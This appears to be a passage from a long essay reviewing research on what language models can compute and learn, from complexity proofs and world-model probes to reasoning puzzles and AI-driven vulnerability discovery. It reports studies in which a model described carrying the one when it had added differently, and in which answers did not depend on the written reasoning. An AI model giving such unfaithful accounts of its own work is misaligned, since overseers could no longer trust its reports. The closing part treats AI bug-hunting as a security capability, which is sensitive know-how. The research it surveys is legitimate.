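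Yudkowsky didn't expect GPT models to factor large numbers. Gradient descent improves a network by small steps, and a network with half of a factoring method usually predicts no better than one with none. He also argued that predicting all this text is harder than being human. But the human brain's task is unlimited in the same sense, since perfectly predicting everything a person sees would require knowing most of physics. Comparing what perfect performance would require doesn't tell us whether GPT models or humans will be more capable in practice.

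### What a transformer can compute

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers, each of which combines information from the tokens so far. Carlini's old objection was that the fixed number of layers limits how much computation a network can do per token, and theorists have made that objection precise.

A ball is hidden under one of five cups, and someone reads out a long list of swaps, such as "first and fourth". A child can find where the ball ends up by following it with a finger. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, tracking the ball isn't in that class. A transformer could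 still handle short lists in a single pass, but no choice of weights would let it answer correctly for lists of every length, so more training wouldn't help.

The limit disappears if the transformer may write down where the ball is after each swap. Each step then needs only the last position and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that writes *t* tokens can do anything a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do in *t* steps. For an input of length *n*, it can do no more than a Turing machine can in roughly *t*² + *n*² steps.

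What a transformer can do therefore depends heavily on the number of tokens. If that number grows only with the logarithm of *n*, the transformer gains very little. With about *n* tokens, it can play the cup game. With about *n*² tokens, it can decide whether an attacker can get from one computer to another through a chain of permitted connections, a task also thought to be impossible in a single pass. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a power of *n*.

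These proofs use idealised transformers, which have a slightly unusual internal design and numerical precision that increases with input length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for transformers with limited precision. It also notes that models given examples of step-by-step reasoning improve even when the reasoning in the examples is wrong, so the steps may help partly by letting the model do more computation.

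If the usual conjectures hold, this technique, which Hutchins dismissed as a patch, lets a transformer solve problems it couldn't solve in a single pass. But Merrill and Sabharwal proved only that suitable weights exist, and large problems could require far too many tokens to be practical.

### Weights, training and data

A network might fail at a task because no setting of its weights can do it, as with the cup game in a single pass. Suitable weights might also exist without training finding them. Or the data might not contain the answer. If someone encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message, and nobody publishes the key, no learner can predict the message from the encrypted version.

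Sceptics often don't make clear which of these failures they expect. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts well-known arguments by the kind of limit they assume. Some depend on tasks that no computer could perform at all or in a reasonable time, some on limits to what a network can represent, and others on the view that language isn't a matter of computation. He finds that surprisingly many, including some that seem to make much broader claims, reduce to the claim that networks can't learn the task from a feasible amount of data.

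He interprets "stochastic parrots", for example, as a comparison with n-gram models, which are Markov chains built by counting word sequences. Such a model can't represent the addition of arbitrarily long numbers. A neural network can represent the method taught in primary school, so whether an LLM can add depends on whether it learns that method in training.

### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known argument that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. In its thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to impersonate one of the two people after cutting the cable. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some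 sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears and sticks are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between language and what the speaker intends to communicate. A system trained only to predict strings has no access to that intention, so on this definition it can't learn meaning. No test score could refute that conclusion, but a system that hasn't learned meaning in this sense won't necessarily get anything wrong, and could still write a working exploit.

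In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, the octopus's inability to help an islander fend off a bear is supposed to show a practical failure, but the argument depends on what the octopus has read. The two islanders whose messages it reads may never have mentioned bears or sticks, whereas an LLM has read survival manuals, hunters' memoirs and physics textbooks. Bender and Koller's prediction about adding three and five, which turned out to be wrong, was also about practical ability.

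The theory of compression suggests how text could contain so much information about the world. If the training data give the distances between 1,000 cities, a network that memorised every distance would have to store 499,500 numbers, one for each pair of cities. A network that learned where the cities are would compress the data better, because it could store two coordinates for each city, or 2,000 numbers, and calculate the distances from them.

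In Bender and Koller's favour, distances alone don't show which way is north, whether the map is mirrored, or that the dots are places where people live. More text can settle the map's orientation, but whether it can tie the dots to real places depends on how meaning is defined. The calculation also doesn't show that training will find the map, which has to be tested by experiment. And the argument from meaning covers only systems trained purely on text. Guerzhoy notes that Bender and Koller left open whether a model could learn meaning from images, or from computer code together with its results.

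### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, is also one of the best-known sceptics about LLMs. One argument associated with him is that small errors accumulate. If a model has a probability *e* of going wrong at each token, and any wrong token ruins the answer, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is

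P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a 200-token answer has a 13 per cent chance of being right (0.99²⁰⁰). For a 1,000-token answer, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes that the model can never recover from an error. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that a program around the model could check its work, go back and try again. Suppose the program checks after every 20 tokens. A block of 20 is right 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). If the program detects every bad block and allows up to five attempts at each, all five fail about 0.02 per cent of the time, so the chance of getting all ten blocks right is 99.8 per cent. This takes about 244 tokens on average instead of 200.

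The result now depends on how accurate the checker is. If it misses half of the bad blocks, about 10 per cent of the blocks it accepts will be wrong, and the chance that the whole answer is right falls to 35 per cent. LeCun's argument is therefore weak where a compiler or proof checker can catch mistakes, and much stronger for tasks such as writing a business plan, where mistakes may take years to appear. Many errors are also harmless, since there are usually several good ways to finish a sentence.

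### A task that next-token training spoils

Bachmann and Nagarajan think next-token prediction has a deeper problem. During pretraining, the network predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than from its own output. They show that this can stop it from learning to plan.

The task is a star-shaped maze. Several paths lead away from a central point, and the network has to find the one that ends at a given goal. It receives the connections in random order, each as a pair of numbers. An easy solution is to start at the goal and trace the only path back to the centre.

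Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks, including a version of GPT-2, on up to 200,000 such mazes. The networks fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new mazes of the same size and shape they did no better than choosing a path at random. With five paths, they were right about 20 per cent of the time.

The correct answers shown during training gave the network a shortcut. Once it has seen the correct first step, it can find each later step by looking up which number comes next, without any planning. It learns this quickly, and after that only the first step is left to learn. To get that step right, the network has to find the whole method of tracing back from the goal at once, because getting part of the method right doesn't improve its guess. When the researchers started a network on a randomly chosen path, it nearly always followed that path to the end, whether or not it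 led to the goal. More data wouldn't have helped, because the shortcut works on every example.

This is a failure of training, since the same networks learned the task easily when the researchers reversed the answers to begin at the goal. Making a network predict the whole path at once also worked in some of the easier mazes. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes another remedy, which keeps ordinary next-token training but adds examples in which a later part of the path appears early, as a hint. Networks trained this way solved longer mazes.

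A chatbot that could write notes might solve the original task by listing the path backwards before answering. Reinforcement learning could reward it for doing so, though rewarding only the right first step would give the network no more information than the correct answer had already given it. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the problem extends to tasks such as writing stories, where an author has to know the ending before writing the beginning. This extension is a conjecture, but they offer a much better argument for doubt than the slogan about predicting tokens, because they identify a specific failure and explain how training causes it.

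### A proof that AGI is out of reach

The most ambitious claim is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, where van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that nobody can create human-like intelligence by machine learning in any feasible amount of time. Guest also co-wrote the preprint that called it mysticism to describe language models as mysterious.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, even one nobody has invented yet. She only has to find, with reasonable probability, a program of limited size that chooses human-like behaviour noticeably more often than chance. The paper calls this problem AI-by-Learning.

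Van Rooij and colleagues base their proof on a puzzle that theorists already knew to be intractable. The puzzle is to look at pairs of inputs and outputs and decide which of two cases is true, given a guarantee that one of them is. Either a short, fast program predicts every output perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could run it on the puzzle's data, labelled as situations and behaviours, and test the resulting program on new pairs. If the program beat chance, the first case would be true, and if it didn't, the second would be. We would have solved an intractable puzzle quickly, so they conclude that Dr Ingenia's method can't exist.

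*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the gap in the proof. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to the puzzle's data, which could come from almost any process, including one designed to be unlearnable. The theorem therefore shows that no method can learn every pattern, which leaves open whether one can learn human behaviour.

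Guerzhoy points out that the same reasoning would "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. He considers the reply that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour might include the hard cases. But if the data include what people write on the paper, learning may become much easier. If the data leave that out, the problem may become as artificial as guessing a secret key. He concludes that van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved that machines can't learn human-like intelligence, but he doesn't claim to have proved that they can.

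Experiments give another reason to think that human behaviour is unlike the puzzle's worst cases. The small network that compressed Wikipedia to 17 per cent of its size had trained on only the first tenth of the text, yet it predicted what people wrote far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues would reply that intractability appears only as situations become more complex, and no finite experiment can refute a theorem about unlimited growth. But they also say that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard they set, which isn't true for ordinary text.

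### Hard problems and dangerous machines

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, uses complexity theory to argue against fears about AI. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on the website of the investment firm Pebblebed, he argues that predictions of catastrophe depend on the word "intelligence", which has no mathematical definition. Computer scientists can, however, define hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities. If the usual conjectures are true, even a superintelligence couldn't solve all of them efficiently. Adams suggests that people could use such problems to contain AI, as cryptographers use them to protect messages.

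Hutter and Legg's mathematical definition of intelligence is a counterexample to the claim that none exists, although nobody can calculate the score and people can reasonably deny that it captures what they mean by intelligence. Adams is right that no machine could be all-powerful, but a delivery company can beat its competitors with a good route that isn't the shortest possible. Security researchers have particular reason to doubt that hard problems are much of a barrier, because attackers rarely break the cipher and instead steal the key or find a bug in the program that uses it.

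### Where theory leaves the dispute

Theory refutes several arguments that people on each side have used, but it doesn't alone show that either side is wrong about where LLMs lead. Sceptics can't rely on the idea that human text sets a ceiling on a model's abilities, or that errors must always compound. A perfect predictor would be brilliant, but nobody is training one, so enthusiasts can't rest their case on that. Theorists have no theorem about which abilities gradient descent will find in a large network trained on real text, and most of the dispute about generality depends on that question.

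LeCun, Bender and van Rooij are educated in the subject, and some of the best technical arguments for doubt come from people who study networks for a living. This counts against the knowledge-gap explanation. A security researcher who learned this material would have good reason to drop Hutchins's "never", but would still need evidence from real models to decide what to expect.

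## Experiments on what language models learn

The example of the 1,000 cities shows why a network might do better to learn a map than to memorise distances, but not whether trained networks actually learn one. The clearest evidence comes from small networks trained on simple worlds, such as a board game or a street grid, because researchers know exactly what the network should have learned.

### The board inside a list of moves

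In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT network on lists of moves from 20 million games in which both sides chose legal moves at random. Each of the 60 playable squares was one token. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board. Every token began as a random vector, so these starting vectors did not encode that square C4 lies next to square B4.

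After training, the move the model rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorising games can't explain this. The researchers trained another copy without any game that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02 per cent.

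A network might manage this with rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which. Li and colleagues used probes to find out whether it kept track of the board. After each layer, the network holds 512 numbers for the latest move. A probe is a small, separate classifier that learns to predict from those numbers whether a given square is black, white or empty, using games where the researchers know the position. The simplest kind, a linear probe, only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares. A slightly larger probe, a small neural network, was wrong on only 1.7 per cent at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 25 per cent when used on an untrained copy of the Othello network.

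Reading the board this way is weak evidence, because the list of moves already determines the position. A powerful enough probe could work out the board from any network that merely stored the moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cautions that the probe may have computed the board instead of the network. Even if the network does contain the board, it might not use it. A thermometer can show the right temperature without being connected to the boiler. But if warming the thermostat by hand switches the boiler off, the boiler must be using the thermostat.

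Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the numbers partway through the network's calculation until the probe's output showed one disc as the other colour. They then let the network finish and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. The average with the adjustment was even lower, at 0.06, on positions that no sequence of legal moves can produce, where the network could not have taken the right answers from a stored game.

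*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. Suppose some weighted sum of the network's numbers is +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so the sum can't be used to recognise black discs. When Nanda and colleagues used a linear probe to label squares "mine", "yours" or "empty", it classified 99.6 per cent of them correctly. A weighted sum can't work out the board by playing through the moves, so the network must have done that itself. They could also flip a disc in the network's record of the board by adding one fixed vector to its numbers at each layer, after which its predicted legal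 moves contained only 0.10 errors on average.

These results refute the claim that a network trained only to predict the next token can learn nothing but surface statistics. But the network doesn't always rely on its representation of the board. In the second half of a game, it often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has shortcuts for this stage, because an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the game goes on. The network also breaks the rules more often than you would expect from its most likely moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability it gave to all illegal moves and found that the total grew during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent by the 58th move.

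The finding extends beyond one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama-2 and Mistral, and could match their internal representations to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy. But an Othello board is much simpler than the real world. The computer scientist Andrew Ng concluded from the original experiment that LLMs build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network uses information about the board, but objects that calling this information a world model doesn't justify a wider claim about understanding.

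### A map of Manhattan

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found an accurate street map inside a network that had been a leading example of a network without one. The network was one of several that Vafa, Chen and colleagues had trained for *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using routes between about 4,600 intersections in Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and directions such as "north" or "south-east". One network learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes with some allowance for traffic, and a third from random wandering.

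All three nearly always predicted a legal turn, but this is a poor test of whether a network has a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that rates the seven columns equally, whatever the position, will suggest legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time, because the columns take so long to fill.

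They designed a harder test using pairs of different routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are valid after both routes, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same ones after each, but the networks mostly didn't. When the researchers drew the street map implied by the third network's routes, it contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They also forced the networks to take detours. When each turn had a 1 per cent chance of being replaced by another legal turn, the share of valid routes from the first network fell from 99 to 69 per cent.

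Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the same networks. The table combines their measurements with those of Vafa and colleagues.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Same-place test (1 is perfect) | Intersections reliably identified from inside | Streets recovered from inside | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 12.7% | 23.5% | 8% |
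| Shortest, with traffic | 31 million | 0.05 | 17.1% | 12.2% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 91 million | 0.50 | 99.6% | 89.2% | 100% |

The third network has a map and uses it to navigate. Beckmann and colleagues edited the network's internal record of the taxi's position so that the taxi appeared to be at a different intersection, one turn from its destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that would have been correct from the false position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in only 8 per cent of trials when they inserted a random intersection instead. They also found an internal representation of the destination's direction. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

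The network fails when it misidentifies its location on the map. It stores about 4,500 intersections as directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to each other. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's is 48 degrees. Since cos 48° ≈ 0.67, a signal for one intersection also produces a signal two thirds as strong for its neighbour, and noise only has to make up the remaining third for the network to confuse the two. The correct signal is especially weak late in a long trip when the destination is still far away, which rarely happens in the training data. Neighbours in this space usually allow the same turns, so many of the confusions are harmless, but some produce an illegal turn.

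When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every turn, the share of ordinary trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, but the share of successful trips with adversarial detours rose from 63 to only 72 per cent. They had to supply the taxi's true position to do this. Vafa and colleagues were therefore wrong to infer that this network had no accurate map, but right that its navigation was fragile.

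Their conclusion also stands for the other two networks, whose internal maps are poor. Of the routes the shortest-route network produced, 97 per cent were the shortest possible, even though it lacked most of the map. The third network had by far the most data, but volume alone doesn't explain its better map, because the second network had ten times as many routes as the first and its map was no better. Random wandering takes a taxi down streets that efficient drivers avoid. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello network trained on random games passed their tests, while one trained on about 112,000 championship games failed as soon as they forced it to make unusual moves.

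This gives sceptics a reasonable argument about LLMs. People write with a purpose, so their text may resemble championship games more than random ones, and may omit much of what a learner would need for a complete model of the subject. But LLMs are trained on textbooks, arguments, jokes and mistakes about the same subject, which may provide some of the variety that efficient routes lack. Vafa and colleagues tried their test on LLMs, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, and it scored 0.21 out of 1.

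### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that could predict orbits would also take the second step. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect. Next, they trained it a little further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. Newton's law is

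F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The formulas that matched the network's answers were nonsense, and each of five samples of solar systems gave a different one. One formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't mention distance at all.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. The untrained network had no information about which intervals were close together, and after 20 billion tokens of training it had learned this only roughly. The lack of a reliable way to measure distance made it hard for the network to find a law that depends on it.

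When Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added some noise during training so that it learned to recover from small errors, it came to represent the shape of each planet's ellipse almost exactly. That is Kepler's solution. To get Newton's, they had to let the network see only the last two positions. If a planet moves from r₀ to r₁ in a short time Δt, its next position is approximately

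r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ + a × Δt²

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes at r₁. Two positions make it hard to fit a curve, but they are enough to predict the next one if the network can calculate the acceleration. With this restriction, a linear probe could read the force from inside the network almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit).

A generic transformer can therefore learn something equivalent to Newton's law from positions alone. But the researchers knew the law beforehand and chose the restriction that favoured it. The network given 100 positions made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. If a description of the orbit predicts better than an explanation of it, training for prediction does not favour the explanation. This is a stronger objection to the idea that prediction leads to scientific understanding than the slogan about next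 tokens, and it comes from people who train networks.

### Rhymes and sums

Researchers can also look for internal structure in a full-sized LLM, though nobody knows in advance what should be there. In 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing and used it on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers use the method to look for features, which are patterns of activity that match recognisable concepts, and to estimate how strongly each feature influences others and the next word.

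In one test, Anthropic's researchers asked a model for a rhyming couplet that began with a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that features for possible rhyme words become active at the end of the first line, before the model has written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature then, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This is the same kind of evidence as changing the Othello board. It also shows that a model that produces one token at a time can plan several words ahead, although Bachmann and Nagarajan showed with their mazes that next-token training can prevent a network from learning to plan.

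To add 36 and 59, the model used two methods at once. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to calculate that the last digit was 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Vafa and colleagues cite other studies in which networks trained on Othello and arithmetic seemed to use a "bag of heuristics" rather than one coherent method. This description is not necessarily a criticism. The rough estimate and the last-digit rule in the addition example are both heuristics, but combined correctly they work for pairs of numbers the model has never seen. Whether they still work on larger numbers has to be tested.

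Circuit tracing is seriously limited because it examines a simplified replacement for parts of the model and can miss what the replacement leaves out. Anthropic's researchers said it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The couplet and sum examples are therefore good evidence that planning and calculation happen inside an LLM, but not that most of its processing is so orderly.

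### Apple's puzzles

The two Apple studies that Hutchins relies on tested models' behaviour and did not examine their internal workings. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) took arithmetic problems written for schoolchildren and changed the names and numbers. Scores varied between versions of the test, which suggested to the researchers that models were matching familiar problems. But some variation is inevitable by chance. The score of a model that gets 90 per cent of questions right will vary by about 3 points on a test of 100 questions, so the best and worst scores among 50 versions could easily be 13 points apart.

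Another part of the study is harder to dismiss. The researchers added an irrelevant remark to each problem, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. Accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model, and by about 17 even for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. A pupil might make the same mistake, assuming that the teacher mentioned the small kiwis for a reason, but a reliable reasoner would notice that they still count as kiwis.

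*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty could be controlled. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight or nine disks. Near this limit, the models also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles got harder. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

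Critics replied that the models had failed because they reached their token limit. If each move takes about ten tokens, a 12-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000, but the limit was 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks, but pointed out that the failures began much earlier. An eight-disk solution has only 255 moves, and the models typically made their first mistake around the 40th.

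*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that it never had to write a long answer. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. When two copies worked on the puzzle together, they had trouble with as few as four disks and often moved them back and forth endlessly.

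A sudden collapse doesn't necessarily mean that a model has reached the limit of its ability to reason, though. If a model makes each move correctly 99.5 per cent of the time, however large the puzzle, LeCun's formula for compounding errors gives it an 86 per cent chance of completing the 31 moves for five disks, a 28 per cent chance for the 255 moves of eight disks, and less than a 1 per cent chance for the 1,023 moves of ten. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a similar model of compounding errors, in which a puzzle's difficulty also depends on how many moves are available and how far each move's effects extend.

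A constant error rate per move doesn't explain all of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in the ten-disk puzzle but failed before the 50th in the 12-disk puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 without any randomness in its choice of tokens, and it collapsed slightly sooner. Unlucky sampling therefore can't explain the collapse, but the tokens the model rated most likely could still have been wrong. The fairest interpretation is that these models knew the method but couldn't carry it out reliably for hundreds of steps.

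The critics were right about a different puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had included such cases and counted the models' answers as failures. They later restricted their analysis to five pairs or fewer. They noted that the models mostly failed even with three pairs and a two-person boat, a version that can be solved in only 11 moves.

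Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-person boats, and with a four-person boat it could take 100 pairs across. That takes 197 crossings, but they repeat a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where the solutions are short but no such routine works, so it had to search.

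Apple did not let the models write programs, because it wanted to test reasoning, not tool use. That is fair for a study of reasoning, but a security researcher assessing what an agent could do should let it use a computer. The models in these studies also date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. By August 2026, Schneier and Rafi were describing AI's mathematical results as the work of PhD-level researchers, so difficulty with long, mechanical puzzles in 2025 was a poor guide to what later models could reason about.

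### What reinforcement learning adds

If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce, then pretraining on human text still limits what it can do, and Hutchins's argument for a ceiling recovers some of its force. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues published evidence for this view. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

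pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) recounts that Yue's team compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that the original models caught up when given enough attempts. Several later studies agreed that the training mainly draws out solutions the model could already find, while making its answers less varied. Suppose, for example, that training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 2 to 60 per cent. The trained model is 30 times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the original model has a 99 per cent chance of finding the answer at least once in 256 attempts.

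Shojaee and colleagues found the same thing on a familiar set of mathematics problems, where ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models when both could write the same total number of tokens. But the reasoning models did better on newer competition problems and on puzzles of medium difficulty. The reasoning models may have abilities that ordinary models lack, or ordinary models may do well on old problems partly because they saw those problems in training.

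The original model can also catch up over many attempts by guessing. Answers in the American AIME, one of these competitions, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63 per cent chance of including the right one. A correct answer among many attempts therefore doesn't show that the original model could solve the problem, unless someone also checks the working.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning creates abilities by making a model better at small steps until it can combine them into solutions it couldn't reach before. The two views may be closer than they look. Suppose training raises the chance of getting each step right from 50 to 95 per cent. On a ten-step problem, the original model succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model about six times in ten, so it looks as though training has only made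 an existing ability more reliable. On a 30-step problem, the original model would need about a billion attempts, while the trained model succeeds about once in five. Training has still only made each step more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem that was out of reach in practice.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* tests the competing explanations on hard competition problems by intervening in the base model, before reinforcement learning (RL). It studies only one pair of models. According to its subtitle, RL adds "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". A few may be enough, since one good choice early in a proof can determine whether the rest is possible.

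A model can also reach a right answer without relying on the reasoning it wrote down. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures this by cutting off more and more of the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer didn't depend on the missing steps. The study finds that rewarding a model only for correct answers doesn't ensure that its answers depend on the written reasoning. Claude's description of carrying the one likewise didn't show how it had added two numbers. Hutchins was therefore right to distrust the appearance of reasoning in a model's text, but wrong to conclude that no reasoning was happening.

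### Structure without uniformity

Networks trained to predict sequences can learn real internal structure and use it, but how much they learn depends on the data, how it is presented and what the task rewards. A network can navigate badly with an accurate internal map, or find the shortest route with an inaccurate one. The claim that such networks only match patterns is false in general. They often do have a world model, but knowing this doesn't help much in predicting how they will behave in situations their training didn't cover.

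Even experts in computer science misjudged these networks. Vafa and colleagues trained the Manhattan network themselves and had access to all its weights, yet they concluded that it was very far from recovering the street map. Other specialists found the map two years later. A security researcher who read the 2024 study and came away doubtful about world models was following the best evidence then available, and would probably have reached the same conclusion with more knowledge of neural networks.

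## What models have done to real software and systems

Security researchers who demand a proof of concept would rather know what software a network has broken than what probes and puzzles can show it has learned. Since 2025, models have broken a great deal of software, some of it belonging to companies that had never agreed to a test.

### The first results, in 2025

In June 2025 an automated system from a start-up called XBOW reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. XBOW had submitted about 1,060 reports, which its staff checked first. Companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and confirmed another 303. Many of the other reports were still awaiting review, repeated somebody else's finding or described something the company didn't want to fix. The leaderboard rewards volume, so first place doesn't show that the system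 was the best hacker in the country. The 433 fixed or confirmed flaws are stronger evidence of its ability, because the companies that assessed them had no reason to exaggerate its results.

Two months later DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source programs without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 that nobody had planted, which are better evidence because an organiser may unintentionally plant flaws that are easy to find.

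That summer Google announced that Big Sleep, its bug-hunting agent, had found a flaw in SQLite, a database built into most phones and browsers. Google's analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw, and Big Sleep found it in time for a fix.

Schneier's essay *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* concluded that AI agents rivalled and sometimes surpassed elite human hackers. Independent tests didn't yet support such a strong claim. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack against a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in results published in April 2026.

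### General models and specialised tools

The DARPA teams combined their models with conventional tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it crashes. Thomas Ptacek once imagined a future of agents equipped with many such tools, but in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) he predicts that general models with almost no special equipment will soon do most of the work of finding exploitable flaws.

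He says a researcher has to recognise a known kind of mistake, such as a program that keeps using memory after releasing it, then work out whether a stranger's input can reach the mistake and what an attacker could do from there. He argues that an LLM's training covers all the documented kinds of mistake, and enough source code for it to recognise how distant parts of a large program connect. The rest is a search in which each attempt either works or fails, and an agent can keep trying after a person would get bored.

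People find the work slow because so much of it has little to do with security. Ptacek recalls expert attackers who had to learn how programs lay out fonts in memory because browsers accept fonts from untrusted sources. A model already has knowledge of fonts. Ptacek estimates that researchers spend 20 per cent of their time on computer science and 80 per cent on jigsaw puzzles of this sort.

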